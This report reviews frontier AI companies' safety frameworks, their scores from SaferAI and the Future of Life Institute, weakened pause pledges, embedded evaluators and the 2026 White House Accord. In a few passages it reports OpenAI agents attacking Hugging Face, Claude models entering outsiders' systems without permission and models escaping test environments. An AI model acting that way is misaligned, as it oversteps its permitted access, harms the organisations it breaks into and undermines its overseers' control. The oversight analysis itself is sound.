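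The frameworks also give little detail about safeguards. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's name for a package of measures against the theft and misuse of a model. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND, an American research institute, but adopts only RAND's goals and not the concrete measures for reaching them, so an auditor would have little to check. Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse also apply only to models it releases outside the company, whereas OpenAI requires extra protection during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that it expects to reach it. Meta does at least describe the attacker its safeguards must withstand, who is competent and motivated and can retrain the model if the company releases its weights.

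At Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, executives decide whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own safety advisers, but a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. Anthropic briefs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but the Institute could not establish whether either can normally veto a decision. Meta's board has a general duty of oversight but no stated power over releases.

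xAI has the most checkable threshold of the five. It sets a numerical limit for its models on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which it developed with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and it lists five steps in making a weapon for which its models must not give detailed help. However, its framework doesn't identify who decides on a release, and the company reserves the right to go ahead when the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has revealed. A precise number is worth little if nothing has to happen when a model exceeds it.

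### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. A framework earns nothing on a criterion it leaves out, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers give a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 marks, so a company that disagrees can see which sentence lost it points.

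| Company | Overall | Governing | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
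| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so a score of 34% should not be read as a failing exam grade. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI also means little, because the scores depend on judging whether a text addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately". Larger differences are harder to dismiss, such as Anthropic scoring four times as high as Cohere for supposedly the same kind of document.

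All twelve companies scored poorly in some areas. Nine scored zero for having a process to find risks they had not already thought of, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI had promised a dedicated workstream for this in its first framework but later dropped it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI would prefer a numerical limit, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, but the companies tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable". The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, mostly because companies describe research they hope to do.

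### How much of the gap is a choice

The last row of the table, the peer ceiling, is the score SaferAI calculated for an imaginary company that matches the best mark any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. In governance, for example, the imaginary company combines practices that real companies have already put in writing: Anthropic's executive in charge of the safety policy (75%), G42's risk committee of senior managers (90%), the board-level risk committee that OpenAI and Naver each describe (90%), Nvidia's regular safety drills and other habits of risk awareness (75%), and Microsoft's internal audit (50%).

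The companies fall furthest short of the ceiling in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%. SaferAI suggests that the ceiling is higher in governance because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long known how to run a risk committee or an internal audit, while nobody has a settled method for estimating the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. If that is right, the gap in governance is largely a matter of choice. Google and Meta are large listed companies that already know how to run an audit department, yet Google DeepMind scored 12% and Meta 15%. The low marks for risk analysis are weaker evidence of unwillingness, since on many of those criteria the companies had no good example to copy.

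The ceiling reflects what companies have written, and they may not be willing to do all of it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the leading five of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The leaders may have something to learn from those companies, but SaferAI also considers that companies behind the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to act on ambitious promises. G42 came third and received several of the best marks, but SaferAI helped it write its framework. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

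SaferAI says that it scores the text of a framework, not the company's conduct. Its scores will therefore be too low for a company with careful engineers and a short document, and too high for one that writes a good framework and ignores it. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company also earns marks for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. It could score well for setting a threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it before doing harm.

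The figures describe the frameworks as they stood around the end of 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### What the Institute's grades add

The Future of Life Institute graded the safety frameworks in force in June 2026, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. It gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. It also graded four companies that have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, one notch below xAI, with a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

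A panel of seven experts set these grades. The Institute's staff gave them a sheet of evidence on each company, and each expert graded only the areas they knew. The panel had no fixed weights for the four safety-framework indicators. The Institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers therefore can't trace Anthropic's B− to particular clauses the way they can under SaferAI's method.

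The Institute also took its indicators for this part of the index, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two studies were independent. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scored almost equally, with Meta one point ahead.

Most of the Institute's evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful because it cannot check them. It often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has good ones but discloses little about them.

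Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Those concerns may well have lowered every company's score, but they less easily explain the order of the companies or why some had no framework to grade. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and outsiders can inspect. That is a serious argument about who should control safety measures, but it doesn't explain why the company has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

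### How the promise to pause weakened

At Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. The evidence for this claim is much stronger for some of the four companies than for others.

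Anthropic made the clearest change. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it restated its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the American government to act.

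Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and it has replaced some hard commitments with public goals. One of the Institute's reviewers describes the remaining commitment as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals plays a major part. Anthropic also explained the change at length, which *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites as proof that a company can revise its framework openly.

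OpenAI's retreat was narrower. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already pose, on three conditions. The change must not raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI has loosened what it requires of a model, but as of June 2026 its framework still included the commitment to halt development at Critical.

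Google DeepMind changed its framework through small edits, which SaferAI traced between the second and third versions. The company used to define one threshold as doubling the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, and now refers only to "historical rates". For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, it replaced specific dangers, such as a self-replicating agent, with "uplift in reference scenarios". It stopped naming the three internal councils responsible for reviews. The framework now also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Each edit makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a pause would be due. One of the Institute's reviewers considers the company's earlier pause commitments effectively void.

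The case against Meta is the weakest, because it rests on a reviewer's remark that the company has backslid. The reviewers also complain that Meta has narrowed the range of risks its framework covers, which is different from withdrawing a promise to stop but could have the same effect.

xAI is not on the Institute's list, although its edits point the same way. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August the first commitment had gone and the second had become "may notify". The draft had also included specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and on tests of hacking ability the model exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

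Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification for its changes. A company may learn that a promise was badly designed, and a rigid rule can tempt staff to interpret a worrying test result as harmless so that the rule doesn't apply. But without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether a company is fixing a flawed promise or backing away from its commitments.

### Whether stopping alone would help

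The companies' main defence is that stopping alone achieves little if rivals continue. Anthropic argued in its policy that its own contribution to the risk would be small if others had weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

The strength of the argument depends on the risk. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so withholding a model makes little difference if a rival's equally capable one is already available without safeguards. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each company's model is a separate source of danger, and stopping work on one removes that source. It is also of little use to the leading company, because no rival has an equally capable model.

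The Institute's reviewers reply that the companies are changing the standards they set for themselves. One reviewer writes that Anthropic's retreat in particular "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Rivals were at least as likely to continue in 2023, when companies first made these promises, as in 2026. The companies added or widened the exceptions as their models came closer to the thresholds, when the promises were about to become burdensome.

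The argument also creates a problem when several companies use it at once. SaferAI points out that when each company measures its risk against its competitors', one that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. Each can then truthfully say that it adds little risk, even though the total risk goes up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a collective slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company has offered to go first. The proposals also leave open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge whether those conditions had been met. Some common body would have to verify the terms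 before they bound any of the companies.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Most of the frameworks promise little outside checking. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. OpenAI requires independent audits of its security controls. The Future of Life Institute found no provision for audits in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

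Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and how it decided whether to continue developing them. The policy provides for outsiders to review these reports. METR carried out several such reviews in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR could see more than the public, and in one review it tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, supplied the material and put together the case that METR reviewed.

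In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to do the same. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research explains what such access would add. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company might have been using it internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. Testing the model also reveals little about whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

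Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened much earlier in development than any final test would have. Apollo has an interest here, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, and gets some support from OpenAI's statement to the Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

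Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture may do honest work, but it would obviously have a lot to lose by offending its client. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its own requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company.

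METR received much stronger terms on 15 October. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then disclose that it removed something and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

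When SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks, no company got any points for a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic giving evaluators the right to publish is therefore an advance, but only some of them have it. The company sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR was the only one in the top tier when the arrangement began. Those in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

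Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI chose them, and each has a particular investigation to carry out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners with valuable work to do and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he argues that they lack the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

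OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, but doesn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly satisfy the Accord, and hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access. Until it does, Altman's stronger pledge remains unfulfilled.

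## The White House commitments of 2023 and the pledges of 2026

Two months before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, it joined Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

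The next table lists the eight commitments, with scores from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack new models, looking for risks such as help with weapons, hacking and self-copying | 3 | 35% |
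| Information sharing | Work towards telling other companies and governments about dangers and attempts to evade safeguards | 4 | 53% |
| Model weights | Store weights securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reports | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Provenance | Mark AI-made sound and pictures so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
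| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Empower trust and safety teams, and advance safety research, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Society's challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train workers and inform citizens | 3 | 35% |

The White House changed which models the commitments covered between the first two rounds of signing. In July 2023, they covered models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. In September, they covered any model more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced.

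Under the July wording, a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could release a better one without red-teaming it, as long as the new model was still behind GPT-4. The September wording required the company to red-team the new model. The change made little immediate difference for OpenAI, whose own best model was already at the frontier. Neither version covered models already on the market, and both let a company release a model weaker than its own best without the promised tests. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went back to comparing models with the industry's best.

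### Scoring sixteen companies

The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

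The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Given this disagreement, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five published the results of adversarial tests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

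The high average for provenance is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, and the researchers automatically gave each of them four points. Without those points, the overall average would be about 50%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give a mean of 17% in their summary and list 11 companies with zero, but their full table of scores has a mean of 23% and ten zeros. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in the summary and all three points in the table. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

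### What a zero means

The companies promised, among other things, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". For the indicator based on this promise, Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Google explained that its Trust and Safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a product's launch. Apple scored zero because it mentioned a Responsible AI team but didn't explain the team's power or resources. Anthropic also scored zero, because it described safety work as a company-wide goal but published nothing about empowering a trust and safety team.

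Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. If Apple had published a paragraph explaining that its team could block a launch, its total would have risen from 13% to 17% without anything changing inside the company. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have done the work. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the public reporting commitment.

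IBM, for example, sells security services but earned no points for protecting its own model weights, because it did not clearly disclose that it used similar measures itself. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences, since the details could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting weights, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

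Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here, because a reward attracts few reports if people don't know about it, so a zero is more likely to mean that the company did not keep the commitment. Salesforce claimed credit for its reward scheme but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The researchers also gave points for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against those steps, so a point does not prove good conduct. Meta, for example, earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

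### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Having two more months to publish evidence is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off (Apple, which signed later, had only about five). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

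Inflection's score supports them. The company signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September group's average. The other six July signatories, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. Part of their lead comes from the scoring method, because the researchers gave points for membership, which they accepted as evidence that a company shared information with its rivals.

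Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their scores can't show whether signing changed what companies did. That would require knowing what the companies were doing beforehand, or comparing them with similar companies that never signed. A company that already ran red-team exercises could earn points for them without changing anything. The researchers' automated search also covered evidence going back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed.

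They also cite an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories after a year how they had met each commitment. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. These findings broadly match the later scores, though in both cases the evidence came from the companies.

### What has happened since the scores

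The scores are almost two years old and are not a reliable guide to the companies' present conduct. The researchers scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024, and the main developers have since released much more capable ones. Companies have also published more about their safety work, including Meta's and Microsoft's safety frameworks, which came out too late to count toward the scores.

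High marks for documented testing in 2024 also did not guarantee that a company could contain its models two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn full marks for red-teaming, which included testing how models interact with other systems and use tools. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These were much newer models, so the incidents do not prove that the earlier testing was poor.

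In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order expressly rules out turning this arrangement into a compulsory licence.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

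Trump's White House obtained its own set of promises on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some commentators call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The new text deals mainly with how a company organises its safety work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of its four layers of control:

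- Each company will have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
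- It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of its board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

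Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The Accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 text did, because it is written for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it is not much more precise. Its promise to "empower" an internal team closely resembles the 2023 promise on trust and safety teams, on which Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all scored zero.

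Whether such a team has real power matters. As the companies signed, the *New York Times* was reporting that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that nobody had acted on them. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives had pressed for faster testing that went ahead without the proper security checks, according to emails seen by the newspaper.

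Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. PYMNTS, a financial news site, points out that the Accord also carries no penalties.

### Progress by December 2026

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring, it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Its members met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the Accord.

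By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA reports that the White House also said the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is a weak form of obligation. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

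Some of the work had begun before the meeting, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already let in outside evaluators of their own choosing.

The deadlines are for setting up teams, committees and contracts. None of the milestones CNA reports is a completed audit, so all six companies could meet every deadline before anyone outside them learned whether any of the controls worked.

### The case for the Accord

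The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord an innovative approach, mainly because companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes. A detailed law might require tests that go out of date within a year. Outside auditors could find a faulty process before it does any harm, and companies could pick a specialist without waiting for the government to license one. If something did go wrong, the audit records would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

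A voluntary promise might also become a legal standard. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the Accord's controls as normal industry practice and apply them even to companies that have not signed it. That would require litigation, which takes time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Accord more modestly, telling reporters that "this is a start".

### Enforcing promises as consumer law

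Supporters also argue that although signing the Accord is voluntary, the government can already punish companies that sign it and then break it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC can use this power against companies that fail to keep their White House commitments, and Cato makes a similar point.

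The legal test is quite broad. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to them. The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains that the law also covers implied claims and half-truths, and that misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

Suppose an AI company tells its customers in January 2027 that an outside auditor is assessing its controls, when it hasn't hired one. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might well rely on that claim. The claim is false, easy to disprove, and important to the buyer, so the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

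The case becomes harder if the company still calls its controls "robust" after an auditor it hired has found serious faults. The FTC would have to show that "robust" meant something definite to customers, and the Accord does not define it. The agency might do better to argue that advertising the audits while hiding a bad result is a half-truth. But the company need not publish the result, so the agency would first have to find out about it.

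A company could also clearly announce that it was leaving the Accord, and customers who bought its products after that could hardly claim that the old promise had misled them. Consumer law is therefore better at making companies honest about their safety measures than at making them keep those measures. It also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, or to use words that nobody could prove false.

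The signs are mixed on whether the FTC would bring even a strong case. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A false claim about an audit would be closer to the cases it still pursues. In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy that treats consumers' expectation of accurate answers from AI systems as grounds for a deception case. If an unwritten expectation can support such a case, a promise signed at the White House should support one more easily.

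On the other hand, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has long been wary of using consumer law against AI companies before anyone has shown actual harm. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, which sold an AI tool that could write fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC.

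Ferguson took a firmer line in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and insisted that companies are responsible for what their agents do. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. The investigation may show how aggressive the agency is prepared to be, but it does not yet test whether the new promises are enforceable, because the attack came before the Accord.

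### The case against the Accord

The Accord names no auditors and sets no criteria for them to use, so even published results would be hard to compare across companies. Each company designs its own controls, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. Weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass, while more ambitious ones that fall short of their design could fail.

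The signatories' promise to develop common standards could fix part of this problem. But the same companies would then write the standards and hire the auditors, and experience with environmental certificates gives reason to worry about auditors hired by the companies they audit.

Relying on outsiders to notice when the controls fail is also risky. PYMNTS reports that when AI models entered organisations' systems during the summer's tests, some of those organisations never noticed. In such cases, an unpublished audit may be the only record of the failure outside the AI company.

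Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, as saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure". She called on Congress to act. Her criticism concerns past efforts and doesn't address whether outside audits might make a difference this time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues more specifically that frontier developers are racing each other while the American public bears the consequences, so only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. If he is right, even a company that wants to keep the Accord will be under pressure to do less than it promised.

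Cato's own doubts are about the government. Cato asks who would decide whether controls were robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, and whether punishment would mean a fine or something closer to a ban, for example through export controls. The Accord does not specify any of this, so officials could be lenient with one company and harsh with another. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them, and a new frontier developer could decline to sign.

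### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation published the resulting ten principles on 4 December at a gathering in Buckingham Palace. LaCasse, relying on a BBC report, lists Microsoft and four of the Accord's six companies among the signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says more loosely that the companies "agreed" the principles, and WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports only that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were present when Ditchley published them. Governments, universities and civil society groups also helped draft the principles.

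The principle closest to a frontier safety framework calls for prudence at the frontier and requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Others hold that AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design, without manipulation or deception, and that those with power over it must answer for how they use it. Under the principles, humans must remain responsible for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill someone, convict them, or deny them medical care or freedom. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), which describes all ten, reports that the text also acknowledges possible existential risks.

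The rest of the ten principles are broader. They describe AI as an essential engine of progress that should serve people and the environment. Its benefits and burdens, including its use of natural resources, should be shared fairly, and it should create more opportunities for satisfying work and for education. Another principle is that all of this applies in the physical world as well as online.

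Few of these could be turned into yes-or-no indicators like those Wang and colleagues used. A scorer could check whether a company had a reward scheme for reporting weaknesses, as the 2023 commitments required, but would have trouble deciding whether it had been prudent. The principle on testing comes closest, but press accounts of it mention no threshold, no tester and no consequence for a model that fails. The FTC would also struggle to prove that a company had deceived anyone by endorsing such general values.

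The drafters did not intend to create a system of regulation, and LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The reports of the launch mention no auditor, deadline or penalty. Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, called the text a beginning and said the foundation would keep supporting international efforts. It may have an opportunity at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI.

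## European and American laws that build on voluntary AI frameworks

Several governments have begun to impose legal duties based on the kind of safety framework that AI companies first wrote voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary code describes one way to do this. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

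### How the European code works

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. A signatory can show compliance by pointing to the measures in the Code that it has followed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. It has to persuade the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, that its own method is good enough.

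The European Commission offers signatories of the EU code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Here the regulator rewards signatories, whereas most voluntary schemes depend on customers to reward members.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The Transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting their models, and the Copyright chapter helps them write the copyright policy that the AI Act requires. Both are for all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

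A company that follows the safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework has to cover most of what companies promised at Seoul, in more detail:

- The company looks for systemic risks and always examines four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
- It tests its models for these risks, usually with the help of independent outside evaluators.
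- It defines measurable tiers of risk, explains why it considers the risk acceptable or not, and estimates when its models will reach a tier they have not yet reached.
- It says which safeguards and security measures it will use at each tier, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It reports its reasoning to the AI Office when it releases a model, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

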